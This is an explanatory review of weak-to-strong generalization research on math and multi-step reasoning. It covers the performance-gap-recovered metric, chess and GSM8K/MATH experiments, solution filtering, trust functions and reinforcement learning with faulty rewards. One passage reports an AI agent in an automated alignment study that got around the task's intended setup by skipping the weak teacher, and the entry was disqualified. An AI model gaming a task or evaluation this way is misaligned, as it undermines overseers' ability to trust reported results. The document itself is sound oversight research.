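# Does weak-to-strong generalization work for math and multi-step reasoning?

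## The question, the measure and the first evidence from chess

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns a task from the flawed answers of a less capable one and becomes better at the task than its teacher. The models are mostly language models, which first learn to predict the text in a very large collection (pretraining) and then train more briefly on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). Most of the early evidence comes from tasks where the model picks one of two labels. Researchers disagree about whether the effect carries over to mathematics, where the model has to write out a solution and each step depends on the ones before it.

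Researchers study the effect because they worry about supervision. Developers steer models largely by having people rate their outputs and training the models to produce more of what the raters liked. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), who introduced the term in OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which no rater could reliably check for safety. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same worry more urgently, since models now generate vast amounts of code.

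An experiment on this problem needs an answer key, but none exists for work that people cannot check. Burns and colleagues therefore used tasks with known answers, with a small model standing in for the human supervisor and a large model for the system that is more capable than its supervisor. They hoped to rely on elicitation, which means bringing out an ability a model already has rather than teaching it a new one. If the large model gained the ability in pretraining, rough labels may be enough to indicate which task it should perform. But training on a weak model's labels also rewards the large model for reproducing the weak model's mistakes.

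### The three-step design

Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half. They fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on the first half with correct labels, then had it label the second half. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on those weak labels. Training the student on all the weak labels, without filtering, is called naive fine-tuning. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the large model's full ability on the task.

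All the language models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Later researchers have largely kept the design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, describes the usual pipeline as the same three steps.

### Performance gap recovered

The three scores combine into one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

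For example, if the supervisor scores 50%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 65%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 50%. PGR would be 0% if the student only matched its supervisor, 100% if it matched the ceiling, and negative if it scored below its supervisor.

If the supervisor instead scores 70% and the ceiling is 72%, a student at 71% has a PGR of 50%, a student at 73% has 150%, and a student at 69% has −50%. Values above 100% are possible because the ceiling is the score of one model after one training run, which another run can beat. On a test of 500 problems, chance alone moves a score near 70% by about two points, which shifts PGR by 7 percentage points in the first example and by 100 in the second.

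This happens in practice, especially in mathematics, because small models trained on correct solutions often improve very little. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one on grade-school math problems. The supervisor scored 11.6%, the ceiling was 12.6% and the student got 9.2%. The student was only 2.4 points below the supervisor, but its PGR was about −243%. With a different pair of models, a gain of 0.4 points gave a PGR of 24%. Where the supervisor beats the ceiling, Guo and Yang treat PGR as invalid and leave it blank.

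*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports an even more extreme case. It applies a similar ratio to simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On one dataset, the floor and the ceiling were equal to two decimal places, and the ratio ranged from +538% to −2,380% depending on the method. A PGR is therefore hard to interpret without the three raw scores beside it.

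PGR also leaves out how well the large model would have done without the weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second ratio, which compares the student with a strong model fine-tuned only on the small set of correct labels available. If that model does better, the weak labels were not worth using, even if the PGR is high.

### Language tasks and chess

Burns and colleagues first tested language models on 22 datasets, covering topics such as commonsense reasoning, ethics and sentiment, which they converted into yes/no questions. Naive fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, later repeated the experiment with a much smaller pair of models and got a positive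 PGR on all 21 datasets where the models had room to differ. PGR was much lower, usually around 10%, when the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

Chess is closer to mathematics because the model has to produce an answer instead of accepting or rejecting one. Each puzzle gives the model the moves that led to a position, and the model must output the best next move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers. The student trained on another 50,000 with the supervisor's answers, and the researchers used 5,000 more for testing.

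PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on the language tasks it rose. The students' accuracy levelled off as the gap between the models widened.

PGR does not compare a student with the same model before fine-tuning, and that comparison matters for chess too. The GPT-4 pretraining data included many chess games, so the large models could solve puzzles without fine-tuning. Training with much weaker supervisors made some of them worse than they were before, which a PGR near zero does not show.

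Training on a weaker model's labels worked when the gap in model size was small but not when it was large. Burns and colleagues therefore tried crossing the large gap in small steps, a method called bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which then labels fresh puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. With two intermediate sizes, this took three rounds of training.

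A made-up example shows why bootstrapping can help. Suppose four models of increasing size would score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on correct labels. If training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels recovers 5% of the gap between them, the largest model scores 23%. If each smaller step instead recovers 40% of the gap between the teacher's actual score and the student's score with correct labels, the scores rise from 20% to 28%, then about 41%, then about 56%. This calculation is optimistic, because each intermediate model is a worse teacher than one trained on correct labels. In the actual chess experiments, bootstrapping still raised PGR, most of all for the larger students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had previously flattened. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on the chatbot preferences.

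The chess evidence is therefore mixed. Students made real gains when their supervisors were near their own level, and using intermediate models extended those gains to wider gaps between supervisor and student. Training a very strong student directly with a very weak supervisor produced almost no gain.

### Copied errors and the confidence loss

One reason a student falls short of its ceiling is that it learns the supervisor's mistakes along with the task. Burns and colleagues measured this through agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. If the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, a student that is always right will agree with it on exactly 70%. If the student agrees on 85%, both must give the same wrong answer on at least 15%. After naive fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy on the language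 tasks, chess and the chatbot preferences.

The copying also showed up during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then dropped before the first pass through the data was complete. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the same explanation for a later case in which a student's accuracy drew close to its supervisor's: a student that fits the weak labels too closely may end up no better than its supervisor, or worse.

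How much a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on how easy they are to learn. Burns and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as a weak model's. The student did far better than the labels it had trained on, since random errors have no pattern to learn. When they built a supervisor whose every prediction the student could reproduce, the student barely improved on it. They also wrote the supervisor's prediction into each question, which made it easy to copy, and average PGR dropped from around 20% to 0.2%.

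To discourage copying on the yes/no tasks, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. The training target becomes a weighted mix:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own hardened prediction

"Hardened" means rounded to yes (1) or no (0), and α is the weight on the student's own hardened prediction, up to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives a probability of 0.3 that the answer is yes and the student gives 0.8, which rounds to 1. Naive fine-tuning would train the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student can keep predicting yes even though the supervisor predicts no.

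For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, and students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. EleutherAI replicated the work at a smaller scale and found only weak evidence that the loss helps.

Burns and colleagues named two ways their setup differs from people supervising a superhuman model, and both could make the results look too good. The first is imitation saliency. A future model will have read vast amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including their errors. Today's large models have had no such practice predicting small models, and in these experiments the larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than the smaller ones did.

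The second concern is pretraining leakage. The pretraining text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, so the ability may be unusually easy to bring out. One partial check used image models pretrained without labels. A supervisor at 56.6% accuracy produced a student at 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%, so the effect does not depend entirely on leakage. But the web is full of worked solutions to school and competition mathematics, so the concern applies fully there.

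### From one move to a written solution

Many of the chess puzzles take several moves to solve, but the researchers asked only for the first move, and the model wrote no reasoning. Each weak label was therefore a single move, whereas in mathematics a weak label is a whole solution. That solution can carry an early mistake through to the end or reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a student that imitates it learns the method as well as the answer. The chess results don't show what happens when a student learns from such solutions. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, found that naive fine-tuning can leave a student below its supervisor on hard math problems.

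A model's chain of thought is the steps it writes before its final answer. Final-answer accuracy is the share of solutions whose final answer is correct, whatever the steps, and process-level accuracy is the share with no error in any step of the chain of thought. Nearly all the experiments use final-answer accuracy, because a program can compute it by comparing two numbers or expressions. The common benchmarks use it too, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

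Two of those benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, come up often. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and MATH consists of harder competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Neither is difficult for leading models any longer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that a model passed 90% on GSM8K about three years after the benchmark's release, and that OpenAI's o1 solved MATH almost perfectly in December 2024. Both are still useful for weak-to-strong experiments because researchers can choose models that do poorly on them. The supervisor models in Guo and Yang's experiments, for example, solved between 6% and 12% of GSM8K.

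The confidence loss does not transfer directly to written solutions. On a yes/no task, the student's prediction is a single probability, and the method sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as yes. Burns and colleagues note that this balancing is practical only when there are few possible labels, and written solutions have no short list of labels. The student assigns probabilities to the next word, and a high probability may reflect common phrasing rather than a correct step. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that the method does not extend naturally to open-ended reasoning. Burns and colleagues suggested that a variant that multiplies the two models' probabilities might be adaptable to generated text, but it performed poorly compared with the main version on the yes/no tasks.

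Researchers working on mathematics mostly measure confidence through the majority answer instead. They sample several solutions to the same problem, take the most common final answer, and use its share of the samples as the confidence. If 8 of 10 solutions end in 4.2, the majority answer is 4.2 and the confidence is 0.8, even if the eight solutions are worded differently. This method needs no answer key, but it makes it harder to tell where a gain came from. When Anthropic had AI agents work on weak-to-strong training, one of them noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right. It skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer, and the researchers disqualified the entry.

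Another widely used method is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes many solutions, a program compares each final answer with the known correct one, and training makes the solutions that match more likely, so nobody has to supply the steps. In a weak-to-strong experiment, however, the student's training can't use the correct answers, so the reward has to come from the weak model's answers or judgments, or from the student's own majority answer.

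## Training on a weak model's solutions and choosing which to keep

A strong model that imitates all of a weak model's solutions learns the wrong ones too, so one remedy is to drop those before training. Without an answer key, researchers have tried to identify correct solutions using agreement between the two models, the weak model's majority answer, and a small network that predicts whether a weak answer is correct.

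### Keeping solutions on which two models agree

Yang and colleagues used Meta's Llama2-70b as the student and three smaller models, Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b, as supervisors. They followed the usual three-step design, using 7,000 GSM8K questions and 6,000 MATH questions for the student.

Stage I of their method picks solutions for the student to imitate:

1. The weak model writes a solution to every question.
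2. The researchers put four of these solutions, picked at random, into a prompt as worked examples. With that prompt and no training, the strong model writes its own solution to every question.
3. They keep a question only if both solutions end in the same final answer.
4. They fine-tune one copy of the strong model on the weak model's kept solutions, one on the strong model's own, and one on both sets together.
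5. On GSM8K they repeat the process once, comparing the answers of the first two copies.

The filter works because an open-ended problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that reason differently seldom give the same one. With Gemma-2b on GSM8K, 88% of the kept answers were correct, although Gemma-2b solves only a quarter of the test problems. When the researchers used GPT-4o to grade the reasoning, it found no error in any step of 73% of the kept solutions, so roughly one in six of the correct answers came with a faulty step.

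### Learning from the weak model's mistakes

Stage II starts from the copy trained on both sets of solutions and uses the weak solutions that the filter removed. The student answers each question ten times. If at least six answers agree, the researchers treat the majority answer as correct, and otherwise they drop the question. They then pair the weak model's solution with one of the student's, marking one as preferred and the other as rejected. If the weak solution ends in the majority answer, it is preferred over a student solution with a different answer. Otherwise, it is rejected in favor of a student solution with the majority answer.

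In one training problem, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. Gemma-2b or one of the other weak models overlooked "twice", added 10 and 5, and answered 15. The student doubled 10 first and got 25, both with plain arithmetic and with an equation. The weak model's solution was therefore the rejected one in the pair, and training pushed the student away from that mistake.

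The researchers trained on the pairs in two ways, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and with a variant called ORPO. DPO widens the gap in probability between the preferred and the rejected solution. The preferred solution can still become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster. ORPO also trains the model to reproduce the preferred solution.

The table gives final-answer accuracy in percent. A few of the MATH scores are calculated from the PGR values that Yang and colleagues report.

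| Test and supervisor | Supervisor | Naive fine-tuning | Best student after stage I | Stage II with DPO | Stage II with ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama2-7b | 33.81 | 42.38 | 63.76 | 66.19 | 68.16 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2b | 25.17 | 29.04 | 60.12 | 64.52 | 63.91 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7b | 59.51 | 61.33 | 68.39 | 70.96 | 72.18 |
| MATH, Llama2-7b | 4.4 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 15.0 |
| MATH, Gemma-2b | 11.6 | 10.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
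| MATH, Mistral-7b | 13.6 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 13.4 | 17.0 |

The strong ceiling can also be calculated from PGR by dividing the student's gain by PGR and adding the supervisor's score. For naive fine-tuning on GSM8K with Llama2-7b as the supervisor, the ceiling is 33.81 + 8.57 ÷ 0.2247, or about 71.95. The result is almost the same for the other two supervisors. On MATH, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 17.8.

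This calculation points to two probable errors in the paper. The printed PGR of 75.71% for the best Gemma-2b student on GSM8K should be 74.71%. An appendix table also seems to swap the Gemma-2b and Mistral-7b rows for MATH, because its scores match the PGR values and the stage II results only when the rows are switched back. Neither error affects the conclusions.

### How much the training added

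The most striking result is on GSM8K with Gemma-2b as the supervisor, where the strong model scored 29.04% after naive fine-tuning and 60.12% after stage I. But the strong model already scored 56.48% without training when its prompt included four of Gemma-2b's solutions. Prompting therefore accounts for about 90% of its lead over Gemma-2b. The two rounds of filtering and fine-tuning added 3.64 points, or 48 of the 1,319 test questions.

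Without examples, Llama2-70b scored only 18.35%, even when the prompt told it to think step by step. Gemma-2b gets about a quarter of such problems right, so most of the four examples it supplied were probably wrong. They probably elicited the larger model's existing ability by showing it what a worked solution looks like, rather than teaching it arithmetic. Naive fine-tuning on all 7,000 weak solutions left the student 27 points below its score with four of them in its prompt.

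The effect of the agreement filter can be measured separately from the rest of the training. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the strong model on all of its own prompted solutions, it scored 58.61%. Keeping only those that agreed with Gemma-2b raised this to 59.21%, a gain of eight questions. The gain was larger with better supervisors, at 2.57 points with Llama2-7b and 3.11 with Mistral-7b. The filter helped far more when the student imitated the weak model's solutions. With Gemma-2b, it raised the score from 29.04% to 42.91%, and a perfect filter that used the answer key reached only 46.40%.

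Stage II gives clearer evidence that the weak model helped. With Llama2-7b as supervisor, DPO raised the student's score from 62.62% to 66.19%. When both solutions in every pair came from the student, its score fell slightly to 62.40%. The weak model's solutions, many of which were used as examples of mistakes to avoid, therefore seem to have contained information that the student's own samples lacked.

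Even so, a better prompt could do about as well as the whole procedure. With more carefully chosen examples, the untrained strong model scored 64.06%, against 64.52% for the best Gemma-2b student after both stages, a difference of six questions. Yang and colleagues point out that choosing good examples without an answer key is hard.

### MATH and OlympicArena

On the 500 MATH test questions, the student naively fine-tuned on Gemma-2b's solutions answered 50 correctly, while Gemma-2b itself answered 58. Scores in this range can vary by six or seven questions by chance, and with the other two supervisors, the naively trained student scored slightly higher than its supervisor. The experiment shows that naive fine-tuning gained little on MATH, but it doesn't establish that the student became worse than its supervisor.

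With the three supervisors, ORPO increased the number of questions answered correctly by 5, 9 and 11, while DPO reduced it by 10, 13 and 7. No single difference is convincing, but each method changed the score in the same direction all three times. Yang and colleagues attribute DPO's declines to its lack of regularization, meaning that nothing in its objective keeps the model close to good solutions.

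On MATH, the agreement filter kept too few solutions to train on effectively, because Gemma-2b and the strong model agreed on only 448 of 6,000 questions. The researchers added solutions on which the models disagreed to bring the set to 1,000, and only about 30% of the answers in the resulting set were correct. The best MATH score with Gemma-2b therefore comes from a training set in which more than half of the solutions had failed the filter.

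Yang and colleagues also report that stage II with ORPO beat the strong ceiling on the hardest MATH problems, levels 4 and 5. This is weak evidence that learning from errors can beat learning from correct solutions. The test has 262 of these problems, and a model that solves 20 of them would gain or lose about four by chance. None of the ORPO students beat the ceiling on the full test, where the best scored 17.0% against the ceiling's 17.8%, so any lead on the hard problems came with a larger deficit on the easier ones.

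A last experiment used OlympicArena, a set of very difficult problems from several disciplines. Llama3-8b-instruct supervised the larger but less extensively trained Llama3-70b. Of 313 test questions, the supervisor answered 37 correctly (11.82%). The strong model answered 39 (12.46%) after naive fine-tuning and 49 (15.65%) after the full method. The gain of ten questions over naive fine-tuning is only slightly more than chance could easily produce. Here, however, prompting did worse than training, as the strong model answered only 27 questions correctly when given four examples from the weak model.

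### Filtering by the weak model's majority answer

The agreement filter relies on the strong model's own answers, so the result is hard to credit to the weak supervisor. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter that needs only the weak model. The weak model answers each question ten times, and the researchers keep the majority answer if its share reaches a threshold. They then fine-tune the strong model on the answers they kept.

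They ran this on the same GSM8K and MATH questions with two pairs of models. Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B, and DeepSeek 7B Chat supervised DeepSeek 67B. In a second stage, the trained student answered the questions that the filter discarded. They added its confident answers to the first set and trained the original strong model again on the combined set. The table gives the best score they found at each stage, with PGR in brackets.

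| Models and test | Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Naive fine-tuning | Majority filter | With second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8 | 80.36 | 75.2 (7%) | 80.28 (99%) | 81.50 (121%) |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8 | 33.2 | 27.2 (36%) | 34.4 (113%) | 35.2 (121%) |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.36 | 75.66 | 62.39 (51%) | 71.11 (83%) | 72.94 (90%) |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4 | 19.6 | 16.8 (66%) | 21.2 (120%) | 21.8 (127%) |

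The Llama 3 baseline on MATH should be 27.2%, as in the paper's results table. The paper's text gives 18.2%, which would make the improvement look twice as large. But a score of 18.2% would mean a PGR of about −60%, and the paper reports 36.17%, which matches 27.2% exactly.

Naive fine-tuning beat the supervisor in all four cases, though on GSM8K with Llama 3 the gain was only about five questions. Filtering then helped a great deal, but it helped much less on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, where a comparable filter raised a student's score from 87.3% to 87.7%. Shi and colleagues don't report the strong models' scores before fine-tuning, which would be the most useful baseline given the earlier prompting result with Llama2-70b.

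The PGRs above 100% should be read cautiously. With Llama 3, the final student beat the ceiling by 15 questions on GSM8K and 10 on MATH, and the gap on which PGR is based is small. The researchers also used test scores to pick the best of many thresholds, which favours lucky runs and would be impossible without an answer key. When they repeated the DeepSeek evaluation on the full MATH test of 5,000 problems, the filtered student scored 19.96%, just under the ceiling of 20.12%, and the best second-stage student scored 21.3%. Six of the ten second-stage students had beaten the ceiling on the 500-question test, but three did on the full test. So the method came close to the ceiling and may have passed it slightly.

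The ceiling model learned from the few thousand solutions supplied with each benchmark, whereas the supervisors were chat models that their developers had already trained extensively. A student could pass this ceiling simply because the supervisors' solutions were better training data in some respects.

### Clean labels or hard questions

A stricter threshold gives more accurate labels, but it also removes the questions that the weak model finds difficult. When Shi and colleagues raised the threshold on MATH to 100%, the mean difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on the five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.79% to 4.31%.

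Too strict a filter lowers the student's accuracy. With Llama 3 on MATH, accuracy rose from 27.2% at a threshold of 30% to 34.4% at 70%, but fell to 22.6%, below the supervisor's own accuracy, when the filter required all ten answers to agree. With DeepSeek, accuracy on MATH was highest at a threshold of 30%, where it reached 21.2%, and fell to 12.0% at 90%. A weaker supervisor's answers rarely agree, so a strict filter leaves few solutions to train on.

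Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse to the loss of hard and varied questions. That is plausible, but a strict filter also leaves fewer examples, and they did not hold the number of examples constant, so part of the collapse may come from having too little data.

The second stage is meant to bring the hard questions back with better answers, and it moved the mix of difficulty and topics closer to the original. On GSM8K, 28 of the 32 second-stage runs beat the first-stage student they started from, but only 12 of 28 did on MATH, where the loss of hard questions should matter more. The full results therefore support the paper's claim of consistent improvement only for GSM8K. Adding the student's answers without checking its confidence usually hurt. In the best GSM8K setting with Llama 3, the score was 78.84% without the check and 81.50% with it.

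### Removing the written steps

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the student needs the chain of thought by repeating naive fine-tuning on GSM8K with only final answers instead of full solutions. The student scored 13.64%, below its supervisor's 14.6% and the ceiling of 30.93%. When trained on full solutions, the student had scored slightly above its supervisor.

Their explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer can still be useful because it shows how to break a problem into parts. A model trained on just the wrong answer would learn only that answer. Experiments that train only on wrong solutions test this idea more directly.

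The comparison is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that written steps are essential. On GSM8K, training with written steps gained 0.4 points and training on bare answers lost about 1 point, and either change could be chance. The paper reports a larger loss on MATH, but its table repeats the GSM8K supervisor and ceiling scores in the MATH rows, and the stated PGR of −31.8% doesn't follow from those scores. The GSM8K result does show that training on bare answers recovered none of the 16-point gap between supervisor and ceiling.

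### Learning when to trust a weak answer

Both agreement and majority voting fail when a model is confidently wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses the weak model's internal activations. A small neural network, called the trust function, takes the activations at the last word of the weak model's solution and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

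Training this network requires correct answers, though to different and easier problems. The researchers had the weak model solve MATH problems, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained the network to predict the mark. They then used the network to score the weak model's answers to OMNI-MATH, which contains olympiad-level problems, and kept the highest-scoring answers. They used the OMNI-MATH answer key to decide how many answers to keep, but not which ones.

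The student then trained by reinforcement learning, with the weak model's final answers in place of the correct ones. Unlike the students in the earlier experiments, it never imitated the weak model's steps. The researchers trained it on OMNI-MATH problems and tested it on AIME, a difficult American high-school competition.

| Weak model and student (all Qwen3) | Weak model | Student before training | Unfiltered weak answers | Trust function | Correct answers |
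|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B and 4B | 4.27 | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B and 8B | 4.27 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| 4B and 8B | 10.91 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that their method recovers about 90% of the benefit of training with correct answers. Unlike PGR, their measure starts from the student's score before training rather than the supervisor's score. This is stricter here because the students were already far better than their supervisors before training.

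Training on unfiltered answers produced most of the gain. For the 8B student with the weakest teacher, it added 7.1 points, and filtering with the trust function added another 0.6. The researchers drew the unfiltered answers more heavily from difficulty levels where the weak model did well, so the set was not quite a random sample. A known problem with Qwen models is that their mathematics scores can rise under reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correctness.

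The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a Llama student, which is less prone to this. Gemma 3-1B supervised Llama 3.1-8B on MATH, with a trust function trained on GSM8K. The student's accuracy fell from 45.76% to 42.96% when it trained on unfiltered weak answers, but rose to 51.08% when the trust function filtered them. Training on correct answers gave 51.72%. This is the best evidence for the method, because filtering turned a loss into a gain of about 27 questions out of 500. The paper reports a recovery of 92.2%, but its formula gives 89.3%.

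The trust function also keeps easy problems more often than hard ones. With the 1.7B teacher, it kept 239 of the 335 easiest OMNI-MATH problems and 14 of the 890 hardest. Of all the answers it kept, 69% were correct. The students still improved on AIME, which is hard. A shortage of hard problems may matter less when the student trains on its own reasoning than when it copies a weak model's.

The trust function requires labelled problems. A developer who has correct answers for MATH could instead train the strong student on them directly, and the student might do just as well on AIME. *Discrepancies are Virtue* proposed this kind of comparison, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not include it. Their results show that a trust function can pick out useful weak answers, but not whether those answers are more useful for training than the labels needed to find them.

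## Experiments that vary the errors in the supervision

Shi and colleagues suggested that wrong solutions can still be useful. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training some students only on wrong solutions.

All their models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Each teacher wrote one solution to every problem in a training set taken from levels 3 to 5 of MATH. The researchers sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was correct, then fine-tuned students on all the solutions, only the correct ones, or only the incorrect ones. The table gives percent accuracy on the 500 MATH test problems. The last column shows the same student's accuracy after reinforcement learning on correct answers. The 82.2 in that column is calculated from another score in the paper.

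| Student and teacher | Teacher | Student before training | All solutions | Only correct | Only incorrect | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B and 1.5B | 59.0 | 60.2 | 71.2 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 80.2 |
| 14B and 7B | 77.8 | 62.2 | 78.8 | 80.8 | 78.2 | 80.6 |
| 32B and 14B | 80.6 | 60.4 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 82.2 |

Only the first row is clearly a case of weak supervision. The 14B and 32B students were larger than their teachers but started about 16 and 20 points behind them.

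The 7B student gained 10 points when trained only on solutions with wrong final answers. Training on the full set gained it only five more questions, a difference that could easily be chance. One of the paper's examples suggests how solutions with wrong answers can help. The problem is to find the last digit of the number of chains of up to ten nested subsets of {1, 2, ..., 10}. The teacher correctly found that there are (n + 1)^10 chains of length n and added up the last digits, but it took the last digit of 5^10 to be 0 instead of 5, so its final answer was wrong even though its method was right. The untrained student used a wrong method, but a student trained on the weak teacher's solutions used the right one and didn't repeat the teacher's mistake.

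Yuan and colleagues go further and write that, averaged over five tests, the 7B student did better with only incorrect solutions than with all of them. Their table shows the opposite: the student averaged 43.77% with only incorrect solutions and 45.57% with all of them. With only incorrect solutions, the 14B student scored 0.26 points higher than with all of them, and the 32B student scored 2.79 points lower. Correct solutions gave all three students their best average.

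The correct and incorrect sets also differ in size and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. The incorrect set contains harder problems because teachers fail more often on those.

### The teacher's ability and the answer key

Yuan and colleagues measure success by the "reasoning gap recovered" (RGR), which is PGR with the student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. When the 7B student trained on the 1.5B teacher's solutions, RGR was 94% with only the correct solutions and 58% with all solutions. Like PGR, RGR leaves out the student's score before training, so it can be positive even when training lowers that score. This happened with the smallest teacher, a 0.5B model that solved 32.2% of the test problems. Training on all its solutions lowered the 7B student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. RGR was still 41%, but it would have been 58% without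 any training. Training on only the correct solutions raised the student's score to 69.2%.

The teacher's training also affected how much the student improved. The teachers in the table had already been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for reaching correct answers through written reasoning. The 1.5B teacher raised the 7B student to 71.2%, while a 32B teacher without this training raised it to only 67.2%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a teacher's ability to reason explicitly matters more than its size or accuracy. But accuracy also matters, since the 0.5B teacher made the student worse despite having the same kind of training.

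The experiment used correct answers in two places. The teachers' own reinforcement learning used them, on problems from MATH, so the comparison with the 32B teacher doesn't separate the effect of a reasoning style from the benefit of practising with an answer key. The "only correct" filter also needs them. Someone who has the answers could train the student directly by reinforcement learning and reach 80.2%. Yuan and colleagues' practical argument for fine-tuning on correct solutions instead is that it took about one twenty-fifth of the training time. The relevant score for supervision without an answer key is 71.2%, although the teacher used to get that score had also been trained with one.

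### Reinforcement learning with wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own solutions, so a wrong answer from the teacher does harm only if the student sometimes reaches the same answer. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (attempt's reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

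Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts match the answer key and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The matching attempts have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. If the key contains a random number that no attempt matches, every reward is 0 and the problem has no effect on training. If the key contains the student's most common mistake, training reinforces that mistake.

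Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that the kind of error mattered more than how often it occurred. When errors are random, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

Learning should slow as J falls and stop when J reaches 0, and the model should get worse when J is below 0. In one cited experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on MATH after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which gives a J of 0.2, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, where J is 0, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4, so the formula doesn't fully explain the results.

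A weak model's errors are less random than this, so Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct answers with the wrong answer that the student gave most often. They also tested training on as few as eight problems and training with rewards that the student generated for itself. None of this supervision came from a separate weaker model, but the wrong labels imitate a teacher that shares the student's mistakes.

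With up to 30% wrong labels, most models did about as well as with correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models did worse when 50% or more of the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. Rewarding the student for agreeing with its own majority answer worked only for a Qwen model with extra mathematical pretraining. One general Qwen model improved for a while and then collapsed because it learned to give the same output every time. Rewarding the student's certainty in its own output led to collapse in every case.

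Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what a model learned before reinforcement learning. When trained on eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B neared its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, but their reasoning supported the final answer less often, according to a language model that graded them. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorizing answers.

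Before reinforcement learning, they then continued the smaller Llama model's pretraining on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on 43,500 long solutions with correct answers. After this extra training, the model improved with all three weak signals, even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the long reasoning mostly failed. This is good evidence that prior training determines how much a student can learn from a poor signal, but the fine-tuning that worked relied on correct solutions.

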